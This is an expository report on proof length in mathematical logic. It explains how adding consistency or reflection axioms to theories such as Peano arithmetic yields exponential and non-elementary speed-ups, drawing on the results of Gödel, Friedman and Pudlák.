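# How adding consistency or reflection axioms shortens proofs

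## What are a theory, a consistency axiom and the length of a proof?

Proof theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects. Most of it concerns which sentences can be proved from given axioms, but a smaller part concerns how long the proofs have to be. Adding a single axiom can make some proofs enormously shorter. A sentence whose shortest proof would fill more paper than the Earth could supply may have a proof of a few pages in a slightly stronger theory. Logicians call this effect speed-up, and Kurt Gödel announced the first theorem about it in 1936. Later work most often adds an axiom stating that the original theory is consistent, meaning that no proof in it ends in a contradiction. Reflection axioms, which are closely related, state that what the theory proves is true.

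### Theories and proofs

A theory is a set of axioms in a formal language, together with rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of lines ending with the theorem, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, makes the slightly stronger requirement that the check run in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

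The language of arithmetic has the symbols 0, +, ×, = and <, the usual logical symbols, and S for "the next number after", so that SS0 stands for 2. The weak theory Q, or Robinson arithmetic, has eight axioms in the version of Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*. They state that 0 is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, that every number except 0 is a successor, how to work out sums and products step by step, and what "less than" means. The two axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). They give a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

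1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y), with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the axiom x + 0 = x, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, by replacing S0 + 0 in line 1 with its equal from line 2.

A fully formal calculus would spend a few more lines on substitution and the laws of equality.

Q settles every particular sum and product in this way, but it cannot prove many simple general statements. For example, it proves 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, and likewise for any other pair of numbers, but not "for all x and y, x + y = y + x". It does not even prove that no number is its own successor. Heck shows this by adding one object to the natural numbers, making it its own successor, and defining the sums and products that involve it so that all eight axioms still hold.

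Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, closes such gaps with induction. For every formula A(x), it has the axiom that if A holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then A holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can recognise them by their shape. PA easily proves that no number is its own successor: 0 differs from S0, and if x differs from Sx, then Sx differs from SSx, because different numbers have different successors.

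A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences about the natural numbers. Consistency is a weaker condition, since some consistent theories prove false sentences.

### Σ1 and Π1 sentences

A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number has this checkable property", where a property is checkable if we can test it for any given number by searching only below a known bound. "There is an odd perfect number" is a Σ1 sentence because we can test whether a number is the sum of its proper divisors by looking only at smaller numbers. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number has this checkable property", as in "no odd number is perfect". The negation of a Σ1 sentence is a Π1 sentence, and vice versa.

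Q is weak, but it proves every true Σ1 sentence. If the sentence is true, some particular number n has the property. A finite calculation verifies this, Q can prove each step, and "some number has the property" follows by logic. The proof may be very long if n is very large. A true Π1 sentence can't be verified this way, because there is no last case to check, and Heck notes that no consistent theory with a checkable list of axioms proves all true Π1 sentences. A false Π1 sentence does have a counterexample, however, and Q refutes the sentence by calculating with that number. So if a consistent theory containing Q proves a Π1 sentence, the sentence is true, since otherwise the theory would also prove its negation.

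### How arithmetic can express provability

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number so that some of these sentences could also be about proofs. Heck's version assigns each of fifteen symbols of the language a different non-zero digit in base 16. The symbol 0 gets the digit for 11 and the equals sign gets the digit for 15, so the formula "0 = 0" has the code 11 × 256 + 15 × 16 + 11 = 3,067. The remaining digit, zero, separates the lines of a proof. Even the two-line sequence consisting of "for all x, x = x" and "0 = 0" has a code of about five trillion.

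A computer can check proofs, so it can decide whether the number p codes a proof in T of the sentence with code q. Heck cites the theorem that Q can represent every computable relation. This means that some arithmetical formula expresses the relation between p and q, and that Q proves all the formula's true instances and refutes all its false ones. Putting "there is a number p such that" in front of the formula gives Pr_T(φ), the Σ1 sentence expressing that φ has a proof in T. The consistency statement Con(T) is the negation of Pr_T(0 = 1), so it is a Π1 sentence, which states that every number fails to code a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

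### What a theory cannot prove about itself

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, every consistent theory T that contains Q has a sentence in its language that T neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's own example is a sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if not Pr_T(G)". If T proved G, then Pr_T(G) would be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would prove it and would also prove the negation of G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.

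The second incompleteness theorem is proved by carrying out that last argument inside T. This takes a somewhat stronger theory than Q, which cannot prove, for instance, that any two proofs can be joined end to end. PA is strong enough. The result is a proof in T of "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent theory with this much arithmetic proves its own consistency. For this to hold, the formula for provability must mirror the ordinary definition of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different formula, due to Rosser, that holds of exactly the same sentences if T is consistent, but yields a "consistency statement" that T does prove.

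T cannot prove every sentence of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". For example, since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence "if Pr_T(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is equivalent in T to Con(T), which T cannot prove by the second incompleteness theorem. By Löb's theorem, from 1955, T proves "if Pr_T(φ), then φ" exactly when it proves φ. Heck credits Saul Kripke with a short derivation. Suppose T proved the conditional but not φ. Then T together with the negation of φ would be consistent, and it would prove that φ has no proof in T. This amounts to proving that T together with the negation of φ is consistent, so this theory would prove its own consistency, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem.

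### Consistency and reflection in order of strength

Anyone who trusts T can express that trust by adopting a stronger theory. The table lists several ways to do this, from weakest to strongest, with PA as T in the examples.

| Principle | Form | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection rule | having proved Pr_T(φ), infer φ | Having proved that PA has a proof of "there are infinitely many primes", conclude that there are infinitely many primes. |
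| Consistency axiom, Con(T) | not Pr_T(0 = 1) | No proof in PA ends in 0 = 1. |
| Local reflection schema | if Pr_T(φ), then φ; one axiom for each sentence φ | If PA proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, there are infinitely many. |
| Uniform reflection schema | for every x, if Pr_T(φ(x)), then φ(x); one axiom for each formula φ | For every n, if PA proves that some pair of twin primes lies above n, then some pair does. |

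The rule applies only once Pr_T(φ) has been proved. Pona and Joosten (2019) point out in *The Reduction Property Revisited* that it gives no new theorems when T proves only true Σ1 sentences. Pr_T(φ) is Σ1, so if T proves it, it is true, and φ already has a proof in T. Without this condition, the rule can produce a contradiction. Let T be PA plus the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, then so is T, by the second incompleteness theorem. But T proves its own inconsistency, so it proves Pr_T(0 = 1), and the rule then derives 0 = 1. The rule must also be restricted to sentences. Pona and Joosten cite a result that the version with a variable, from "for every x, Pr_T(φ(x))" to "for every x, φ(x)", is as strong as the uniform reflection schema.

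Con(T) is the reflection axiom for 0 = 1, and Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection*, count it among the weakest reflection axioms. If T proved a false Π1 sentence, it would also refute that sentence by calculating with a counterexample, and so would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalised in PA, so over PA, Con(T) implies the reflection axiom for every Π1 sentence. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, record an equivalence of this kind over a much weaker theory, for a somewhat narrower class of sentences. The argument from Con(T) does not apply to the sentence about twin primes in the table, which is not Π1 in form because it states that for every number there is a larger pair.

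Local reflection is properly stronger than Con(T). Its instance for the sentence "not Con(T)" is that if T proves its own inconsistency, then T is inconsistent. Local reflection also gives Con(T), so T does not prove its own inconsistency, which means that T + Con(T) is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency. Repeating the argument gives the consistency of the theory obtained by adding this new consistency statement, and so on. Beklemishev (1995) showed in *Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency* that, for sufficiently strong T, T with local reflection added once proves the same Π1 sentences as T with consistency statements added one after another through all the finite stages.

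Uniform reflection adds the step from each case to the generalisation, which Q could not take with x + y = y + x. Łełyk and Nicolai describe it as well known that the uniform schema is properly stronger than the local one. A 1968 theorem of Kreisel and Levy illustrates its strength. Primitive recursive arithmetic is a theory between Q and PA that has induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Adding the uniform reflection schema for its own proofs gives exactly PA, which has induction for every formula.

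### Measuring proofs

The symbol length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and the step length is the number of lines. Step length never exceeds symbol length, and it can be much smaller because a single line may contain a very long formula. Some speed-up theorems hold for one measure but not the other. In this report, "length" alone means symbol length. Pudlák observes that the length of a sentence's shortest proof can differ between two sets of axioms even when they have the same theorems.

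In the notation S…S0, the name of one million has 1,000,001 symbols, and a proof that mentions it must be at least that long. Pudlák therefore writes numerals in binary, as terms built by doubling. For example, 6 is 0 + 2 × (1 + 2 × 1). One million then takes 20 binary digits, and the length of a numeral grows like the logarithm of the number. Large numbers also arise from coding formulas, because Pr_T(φ) contains a numeral for the code of φ. The code of "0 = 0" is 3,067, which takes 3,068 symbols in the S…S0 notation but 12 binary digits. A formula of m symbols has a code of up to 16 to the power m, so its S…S0 numeral is exponentially longer than the formula. Łełyk and Nicolai give up the S…S0 notation for this reason. The bounded consistency statement Con_T(n) rules out only contradictions with proofs of at most n symbols, and binary numerals keep its length much shorter than n.

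Following Pudlák, let ‖φ‖_T stand for the length of the shortest proof of φ in T. A theory S has speed-up f over T if

‖φ‖_T > f(‖φ‖_S)

for some sentences φ that both theories prove. A single such sentence would be no great news, since one can always take φ itself as a new axiom and prove it in one line. The interesting theorems concern one fixed axiom that shortens the proofs of infinitely many sentences. Nor can the axiom be something that T already proves. If it has a T-proof of c symbols, then pasting that proof in front of any proof in S gives a proof in T that is only c symbols longer. Large savings from a single axiom require one that T cannot prove, and the second incompleteness theorem guarantees that Con(T) qualifies.

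How much a speed-up is worth depends on how fast f grows.

| n | n² | 2 to the n | tower of n twos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 2 to the 65,536, a number of 19,729 digits |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | far beyond decimal notation |

Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, is the mildest, and Pudlák ignores differences of that size when comparing proof systems. Exponential growth is already enough to make proofs too long to write down, since no one will ever write 10^30 symbols. A function is elementary if some fixed number of nested exponentials bounds it, say 2^(2^n). The tower function is non-elementary because the height of the tower increases with n and eventually exceeds any fixed height. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 how to rewrite any proof in pure logic without the cut rule, the formal counterpart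 of appealing to a lemma. The resulting increase in length is also non-elementary.

Many computable functions grow faster than the towers, and some functions have no computable upper bound. For example, let L(n) be the smallest number such that every theorem of Q with at most n symbols has a proof of at most L(n) symbols. If a program could compute an upper bound on L(n) for every n, it could also decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of Q, by computing the bound and checking every sequence of symbols up to that length. Heck proves that no program can decide this, so no computable function bounds L. Similarly, if the speed-up of S over T exceeds every computable function, no program can take the length of a proof in S and always return an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of the same theorem in T.

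## What did Gödel claim about proof length in 1936?

Gödel's "Über die Länge von Beweisen" ("On the length of proofs") is a two-page note in the proceedings of a mathematical colloquium. According to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021), Gödel was the first to study the length of proofs, and this was his only paper on it.

### The claim and its history

The note compares arithmetic of different orders. First-order arithmetic, which is PA, has variables for numbers only. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Each order proves everything the order below it proves, and more. For example, second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA). It can define truth for the sentences of PA using its variables for sets, and then show by induction on the length of proofs that PA proves only true sentences.

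Gödel claimed that, if length means the number of lines, no computable function bounds the length of a sentence's shortest proof in order i in terms of the length of its proof in order i + 1. Order i + 1 therefore has speed-up f over order i for every computable function f. If f is the tower function, for example, a sentence with a ten-line proof in second-order arithmetic might need more lines in PA than a tower of ten twos. For each f there must be infinitely many such sentences, because otherwise adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable bound for all sentences.

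Gödel's note measures a proof's length by its number of steps. It does not prove the claim, and Buss reports that Gödel never supplied a proof. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved versions that measure length in symbols. Burel (2011), in *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*, credits Rohit Parikh with proving the version for steps for first-order and second-order arithmetic in 1973, and Jan Krajíček with extending it to all orders in 1989. Both worked with a form of arithmetic that has predicates for "x + y = z" and "x × y = z" instead of the function symbols + and ×. In the abstract of *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994), Buss announces the "first publicly known proof" for arithmetic with the usual function symbols.

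Calude and Staiger (2022) write in *Long and short proofs* that mathematicians rediscovered the note after its English translation, which appeared in Gödel's *Collected Works* in 1986. The theorems of Mostowski, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, and Parikh all predate the translation.

### A sentence about the length of its own proofs

When length means the number of symbols, one example shows where the savings come from. Let Φ be the sentence "This sentence has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols", where N is a huge number. Calude and Staiger suggest an N larger than the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe, roughly 10^80, so that nobody could write out a proof of N symbols even with one symbol on each particle. Let N be 10^100. Its binary numeral has only 333 digits, so it fits easily in a formula.

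Φ cannot refer to itself by containing its own code number. The code of a formula with m symbols has about 4m binary digits, so the numeral would be longer than the sentence that was supposed to contain it. The solution is to describe the code indirectly:

1. Let Short(y) be the formula "the sentence with code y has a PA-proof of fewer than N symbols".
2. Let D(x) be the formula "for every y, if y is the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x in place of the variable in the formula with code x, then not Short(y)".
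3. Let d be the code of D(x), and let Φ be the sentence D(d).

Φ is therefore about the sentence that results from putting the numeral for d in place of x in D(x). That sentence is D(d), which is Φ itself. PA can verify the substitution by calculation, so it proves

Φ if and only if not Short(Φ),

where Short(Φ) is Short(y) with the code of Φ for y. Putting "has a PA-proof" in place of "has a PA-proof of fewer than N symbols" gives Gödel's unprovable sentence G.

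### PA has no short proof of Φ

Suppose p is a PA-proof of Φ with fewer than N symbols. Then Short(Φ) is true, and it can be proved in PA by checking p line by line. PA also proves that Φ implies the negation of Short(Φ), so it proves the negation of Φ. But p is a proof of Φ, so PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, every PA-proof of Φ has at least N symbols.

The argument uses consistency only at the end, and needs only a bounded form of it. Pudlák shows that, with a suitable formalisation, PA can verify a proof of n symbols in at most a fixed power of n symbols. The contradiction would therefore have at most N^k symbols for some fixed k, so it is enough to assume the bounded consistency statement Con_PA(N^k). The argument fails without any such assumption, because an inconsistent PA proves every sentence and so could have a short proof of Φ, which would make Φ false.

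### PA has a long proof of Φ

Φ states only that it has no short proof, so it is true if PA is consistent. PA can prove Φ by ruling out every possible short proof. In the sixteen-character coding, there are fewer than 16^N strings of fewer than N characters, and for each one, a calculation in PA shows that it is not a proof of Φ. PA also proves that the list of strings is complete, so it proves that Short(Φ) is false and therefore proves Φ.

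The length of this proof is about 16^N times the number of symbols needed to check a single string, which is at most a fixed power of N. For N = 10^100, the number of symbols in the proof has more than 10^100 digits.

PA has shorter proofs of Φ than the one that checks every string. Pudlák proved in 1986 that PA has a proof of Con_PA(n) whose length is at most a fixed power of n. Since Φ follows from Con_PA(N^k) by a short argument in PA, the shortest PA-proof of Φ is also at most a fixed power of N. This proof is far shorter than 16^N symbols, but it still has at least 10^100.

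In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss quotes, Gödel asked how fast a machine could decide whether a formula of pure logic has a proof of n symbols. Trying every string takes time exponential in n, but Gödel thought it "completely within the realm of possibility" that the best machine would need time proportional only to n or n². Buss points out that this would imply P = NP, meaning that computers could solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time.

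### PA plus Con(PA) has a short proof of Φ

The argument that Φ has no short proof relied on the consistency of PA. In the theory PA + Con(PA), consistency is an axiom, so the argument itself becomes a proof of Φ:

1. Assume Short(Φ).
2. Then Φ has a PA-proof, so Pr_PA(Φ).
3. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, and Short(Φ) is one by assumption, so Pr_PA(Short(Φ)).
4. PA proves "if Short(Φ), then not Φ". Together with line 3, this gives Pr_PA(not Φ).
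5. By lines 2 and 4, PA proves both Φ and its negation, so Pr_PA(0 = 1). This contradicts the axiom Con(PA).
6. So the assumption is false, which means that Φ is true.

Only the appeal to Con(PA) in line 5 goes beyond PA. The general fact behind line 3 has a single proof by induction in PA, which works for every N.

The argument does not check the strings one by one, and N appears in it only as a numeral. Pudlák's estimates for the separate steps imply that the length of the whole proof is at most a fixed power of the number of binary digits in N. Replacing 10^100 with 10^200 roughly doubles the number of digits, from 333 to 665, so the bound on the short proof grows by only a constant factor. The shortest proof in PA, meanwhile, grows by a factor of 10^100.

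Second-order arithmetic also has a short proof of Φ, which consists of a proof of Con(PA) followed by the six lines above. This is the kind of saving Gödel described, except that length is measured here in symbols rather than steps. The same construction works at each higher order, starting with a sentence about its own proofs in second-order arithmetic.

### Larger savings from shorter descriptions

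N can be too large for anyone to write out as a numeral, as long as a short formula defines it. Solovay (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, works through the example with a tower of 999 twos, measuring a proof by its code number instead of its number of symbols. The code number is roughly exponential in the number of symbols, so switching measures changes the height of the tower by only about one.

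Solovay notes that the tower function can be replaced by any computable function that PA proves has a value for every input, such as Ackermann's function, which eventually outgrows the towers. Let f be an increasing function of this kind, and let N = f(n). The short proof in PA + Con(PA) contains a fixed definition of f and a numeral for n, which has about log n digits. For large n, this proof has fewer than n symbols, while every proof in PA has at least f(n). So PA + Con(PA) has speed-up f over PA, and so does second-order arithmetic.

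The example does not settle Gödel's claim, which is about the number of steps. A line can contain a formula of any length, so infinitely many proofs have fewer than N lines, and a proof in PA cannot check them one by one. The later proofs for step counts needed further ideas.

A computer has checked the part of the argument that concerns PA alone, which Saitou and Noguchi (2026) wrote in the proof language Lean in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. For a computable function f and any number e, they use a sentence stating that it has no proof itself with a code below f(e). They prove that the sentence is true, that the theory proves it, and that every proof of it has a code of at least f(e). Their theorem covers PA and many other theories, but it assumes that the theory proves only true Σ1 sentences, a stronger condition than consistency.

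One of their examples uses a tower-like function whose value is 16 at 2 and 2^256 at 3. In their system, a proof of n characters has a code of around 2^n. They suggest taking e = 10^9, which gives a provable sentence whose proofs are all too long for any human to write or read.

### Comparison with Gödel's unprovable sentence

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes a sentence like Φ as the "bounded-proof analogue" of G. The table assumes that PA is consistent.

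| | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Content | G has no PA-proof. | Φ has no PA-proof of fewer than N symbols. |
| True? | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in PA | None | Only proofs of at least N symbols |
| Proofs in PA + Con(PA) | A short one | A short one |
| PA plus the negation | Consistent | Inconsistent |

PA can prove Φ but not G because Φ is only about strings up to length N. A proof in PA can check all of these, whereas G is a Π1 sentence with no last case to check. The shortest proof of Φ gets longer as N grows.

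The proof from Con(PA) is essentially the same for both sentences, because it never goes through the list.

PA proves Φ, so PA plus the negation of Φ is inconsistent, but when N is a tower of 999 twos, any derivation of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write down. One can turn such a derivation into a PA-proof of Φ by contradiction that is at most polynomially longer. Since every PA-proof of Φ has at least N symbols, the derivation must have at least some fixed root of N symbols.

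## How much does a consistency axiom shorten proofs?

Bounded consistency statements also have long proofs in T and short ones in T + Con(T). Unlike the sentence Φ, which can seem contrived because it concerns only its own proofs, they do not refer to themselves. When n is written in binary, the length of the bounded consistency statement Con_T(n) is a constant plus a multiple of log n.

If T is consistent, all these sentences are true, and T can prove each of them, as it can Φ, by checking exponentially many strings. A proof has at least as many symbols as the sentence it proves, and Con_T(n) has about log n symbols. So the length of the shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) is between about log n and an exponential in n. Two theorems narrow this range to between a fixed root of n and a fixed power of n.

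### The lower bound

Harvey Friedman proved the first lower bound in an unpublished manuscript of 1979, and Pavel Pudlák published sharper results in 1986. In the version that Pudlák gives in his handbook chapter, T is a consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms a program can recognise in polynomial time. For every such T there is a number ε > 0 such that, for all n,

‖Con_T(n)‖_T > n^ε.

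If ε were 1/2, for example, every proof of Con_T(10^100) in T would have more than 10^50 symbols.

As in the argument about Φ, the proof requires that T can verify an m-symbol proof in at most m^k symbols, for some fixed k. Pudlák obtains this verification from a computation. A machine can check the m-symbol proof in a number of steps polynomial in m, and its run can be recorded as a string of bits. The record is correct if each small group of bits satisfies certain conditions. T can prove these conditions one at a time, and there are only polynomially many of them.

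Pudlák shows that even Q, which cannot prove x + y = y + x for all numbers, has short proofs of the numerical instances of such laws. The length of these proofs is at most polynomial in the number of digits.

For any number m, let Φ_m be the sentence "This sentence has no T-proof of at most m symbols", constructed in the same way as Φ. The lower bound follows in four steps:

1. T has no proof of Φ_m with at most m symbols. As with Φ, such a proof would lead to a contradiction in T, with at most g(m) symbols for some polynomial g.
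2. T can prove the general statement behind step 1: for every m, if Φ_m has a T-proof of at most m symbols, then T has a proof of a contradiction with at most g(m) symbols. This takes a single proof, whose length does not depend on m.
3. Substituting the numeral for a particular m gives a T-proof of "if Con_T(g(m)), then Φ_m". Its length is at most a power of log m.
4. Any T-proof of Con_T(g(m)), followed by the proof from step 3, is a T-proof of Φ_m. By step 1 the combined proof has more than m symbols. So the proof of Con_T(g(m)) has more than m symbols, less a power of log m.

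Let n = g(m). If g(m) grows like m^k, then m is about the k-th root of n, so the theorem holds with an ε slightly below 1/k. For example, if g(m) is about m^2, then a T-proof of Con_T(10^12) needs roughly a million symbols.

The exponent therefore depends on how efficiently T can verify its own proofs. In his 1979 manuscript, Friedman assumed that verification squares the length, and his argument used it twice, which gave the exponent 1/4. *Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) uses it only once, which improves the exponent to 1/2. Friedman also came to think that verification really takes close to m symbols, perhaps with a logarithmic factor, which would bring the exponent close to 1. If verification took exponentially many symbols, the same argument would give a bound of only about log n, which is no better than the length of the sentence.

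Pudlák (2016) explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that the lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Con(T) is equivalent to "for every n, Con_T(n)". If T proved Con(T) in c symbols, it could prove any Con_T(n) by substituting the numeral for n, using about c symbols plus a multiple of log n. For large n this is less than n^ε, which contradicts the lower bound. Pudlák notes that this is a roundabout proof of Gödel's theorem, but that it justifies calling Friedman's bound a finite version of that theorem.

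### The upper bound

Friedman also asked whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is at most a power of n. It does. Pudlák's 1986 result for PA also holds for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and for every finitely axiomatized theory that can code finite sequences. Such a theory can define truth for sentences up to any given depth of nested connectives and quantifiers, though not for all its sentences at once, and each definition is polynomially long. Since a proof of n symbols contains no formula deeper than n, T can show in turn that proofs of length 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n contain only true lines, and therefore not 0 = 1. Each n needs its own truth definition, so these proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

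In 1987 Pudlák brought the two bounds close together for a version of logic with a rule for naming an object once it has been proved to exist. In this logic, up to constant factors, the shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) has at least n/(log n)² symbols and, if T has finitely many axioms, at most n.

A program can also construct these proofs in time polynomial in n, according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020). Pudlák conjectured that T does not have polynomially long proofs of the bounded consistency of the stronger theory T + Con(T). This was still an open question as of Monroe (2026), *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*.

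### From a power of n to log n

In T + Con(T), the proof of Con_T(n) consists of the axiom "for every n, Con_T(n)" and a substitution.

| Proof of Con_T(n) | Number of symbols |
|---|---|
| In T, by checking every string | exponential in n |
| In T, by partial truth definitions | at most a fixed power of n |
| In T, by any method | more than n^ε |
| In T + Con(T) | a fixed number plus a multiple of log n |

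This is already an exponential speed-up. If the short proof has L symbols, then n can be exponential in L, and every proof in T has more than n^ε symbols. Doubling L roughly squares the lower bound on proof length in T.

The saving is at most exponential because the sentence must contain the numeral for n. A larger saving requires a number whose description is much shorter than its numeral, as in Solovay's version of Φ.

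### The speed-up theorem

Let f be an increasing computable function, and let φ(x, y) be a formula that expresses "y = f(x)". Pudlák uses the sentence

for some y, φ(n, y) and Con_T(y),

or Con_T(f(n)) for short. It contains a numeral for n but none for f(n). He places two conditions on f:

- T proves that f is total, meaning that for every x there is exactly one y with φ(x, y).
- Whenever f(n) = m, T has a proof of φ(n, m) whose length is at most a power of the number of digits in n and m.

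The second condition is a mild restriction, because for every computable function f there is a function g that is at least as large and satisfies it. If a machine computes f, let g(n) be 2 to the power of the number of steps it takes on input n. A machine that runs for s steps can print at most s binary digits, so g(n) is at least as large as f(n). Checking whether y = g(n) is easy, because the machine only needs to run for about as many steps as y has binary digits.

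The theorem states that there is a number δ > 0 such that every T-proof of Con_T(f(n)) has at least f(n)^δ symbols, while T + Con(T) has a proof whose length is at most a multiple of log n. T + Con(T) thus has at least the speed-up f over T for every such f, since one can start from a faster-growing function to make up for the exponent δ. (Pudlák gives a similar logarithmic bound for proving in T that Con_T(f(n)) has a T-proof.)

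The short proof starts from two general statements. The axiom Con(T) gives "for every y, Con_T(y)", and T proves "for every x there is a y with φ(x, y)". Together they imply

for every x there is a y with φ(x, y) and Con_T(y).

This derivation has a fixed length. Substituting the numeral for n gives Con_T(f(n)) and adds a number of symbols proportional to log n. The proof never calculates f(n).

For the lower bound, suppose that T has a proof of Con_T(f(n)) with s symbols, and let m = f(n). T can extend this proof to one of Con_T(m), the ordinary bounded consistency statement with the numeral for m:

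1. The given proof shows that some y satisfies both φ(n, y) and Con_T(y).
2. T proves that only one y satisfies φ(n, y), in a number of symbols proportional to log n.
3. T proves φ(n, m) by calculation. By the second condition on f, this takes at most a power of log m symbols.
4. So the y in line 1 is m, and Con_T(m) follows.

By the Friedman–Pudlák bound, the extended proof has more than m^ε symbols. The extension added only a power of log m, which is negligible next to m^ε when m is large. The original proof therefore has at least m^δ symbols, for an exponent δ slightly smaller than ε.

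### A tower of twos

Let T be PA and let f(n) be a tower of n twos, with f(0) = 1 and f(n + 1) = 2 to the power f(n). PA proves by induction that f(n) exists for every n. It is easy to check whether a given number is a tower of n twos by counting zeros in binary. For example, 65,536 is a 1 followed by 16 zeros, 16 is a 1 followed by 4 zeros, 4 is a 1 followed by 2 zeros, and 2 is a 1 followed by 1 zero. The count reaches 1 at the fourth step, so 65,536 is a tower of four twos.

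The theorem does not give a value for δ. The table uses two assumed values, 1/2 and 1/100, purely for illustration.

| n | f(n) | f(n)^δ if δ = 1/2 | f(n)^δ if δ = 1/100 | Binary digits in n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 4 | about 1.03 | 2 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 256 | about 1.12 | 3 |
| 5 | a number of 19,729 digits | a number of 9,865 digits | a number of 198 digits | 3 |

For n = 3 and n = 4 the lower bound is useless, because the sentence itself is longer than the bound once the definition of a proof is written out in full. Suppose, again for illustration, that the proof in PA + Con(PA) has a fixed part of a million symbols. The proofs for n = 4 and n = 5 then have the same length, because both numbers have three binary digits. In PA, however, every proof for n = 5 has more than 10^197 symbols, even with δ = 1/100. For n = 6, the number of digits in the lower bound is itself a number with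 more than 19,000 digits.

A smaller δ would only delay the jump. If δ were 1/1,000,000, the bound for n = 5 would be barely above 1, but the bound for n = 6 would still be far too large to write out in decimal. Friedman has worked on the harder problem of finding numerical bounds for formal systems close to mathematical practice. In 2017 he called the state of that work "rather unclear".

The speed-up is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed number of nested exponentials can bound it. To see why two are not enough, let L be the length in symbols of the shortest proof of Con_PA(f(n)) in PA + Con(PA). L is at most c log n for some constant c. With logarithms to base 2, 2^L is at most n^c, so 2^(2^L) is at most 2^(n^c). But every proof of Con_PA(f(n)) in PA has at least f(n)^δ symbols, which is 2 to the power δ × f(n − 1). Since f(n − 1) is a tower of n − 1 twos, δ × f(n − 1) eventually exceeds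 n^c. Each additional exponential removes one more level from the tower, but for any fixed number of exponentials, the remaining tower still outgrows every power of n.

The height of the tower grows exponentially with the length L of the short proof, because L is at most c log n and so n is at least 2^(L/c).

### Faster-growing functions

The short proof requires a proof that f is total. Without one, it would have to show that f(n) exists for the particular n, which might take a very long calculation. The size of the explicit speed-up therefore depends on which functions T can prove total, and Pudlák observes that stronger theories can generally prove faster-growing functions total. For example, a theory with exponentiation but very little induction cannot prove that a tower of n twos exists for every n.

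*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) uses a standard scale of fast-growing functions. It begins with F_0(n) = n + 1, and each later function applies the previous one n + 1 times. This gives F_1(n) = 2n + 1 and F_2(n) = (n + 1) × 2^(n+1) − 1, while F_3 grows at least as fast as the towers. The function F_ω(n) = F_(n+1)(n) follows all the functions with finite indices and eventually outgrows each of them. The scale continues through larger infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

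PA proves that each function on this scale below the ordinal ε0 is total, but not the function at ε0 itself. Here ε0 is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and is unrelated to the exponent ε. So PA + Con(PA) has explicit speed-ups over PA at every level below ε0.

Uniform reflection extends this range, but Con(PA) does not, because Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence and, as Freund and Pakhomov note, adding Π1 axioms gives no new provably total functions. They also note that the totality of F_ε0 is equivalent to uniform reflection for PA restricted to sentences of the form "for every x there is a y with this checkable property". The lower-bound argument still works for F_ε0, or for a similar function whose values are easier to check, because it needs T to prove only that the value is unique. PA with uniform reflection therefore has a larger explicit speed-up over PA than the theorem provides for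 PA + Con(PA).

This does not rank the two axioms by their overall effect on proof length. Pudlák notes that a theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski gives a speed-up beyond every computable function without requiring the new theory to prove Con(T). His own theorem has the advantage of identifying the sentences with shorter proofs, which are logically very simple. When f is primitive recursive, as the tower function is, Con_T(f(n)) amounts to a claim that one particular number has a property a simple program can check.

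### Sentences about proofs and sentences about numbers

The theorem shows that proofs get shorter only for sentences about proofs in T. Con_PA(f(5)), for example, is about which strings of symbols follow from the axioms of PA, and a mathematician working on prime numbers has no obvious use for it. The theorem does not show whether Con(PA) shortens the proof of any statement that people already wanted to prove.

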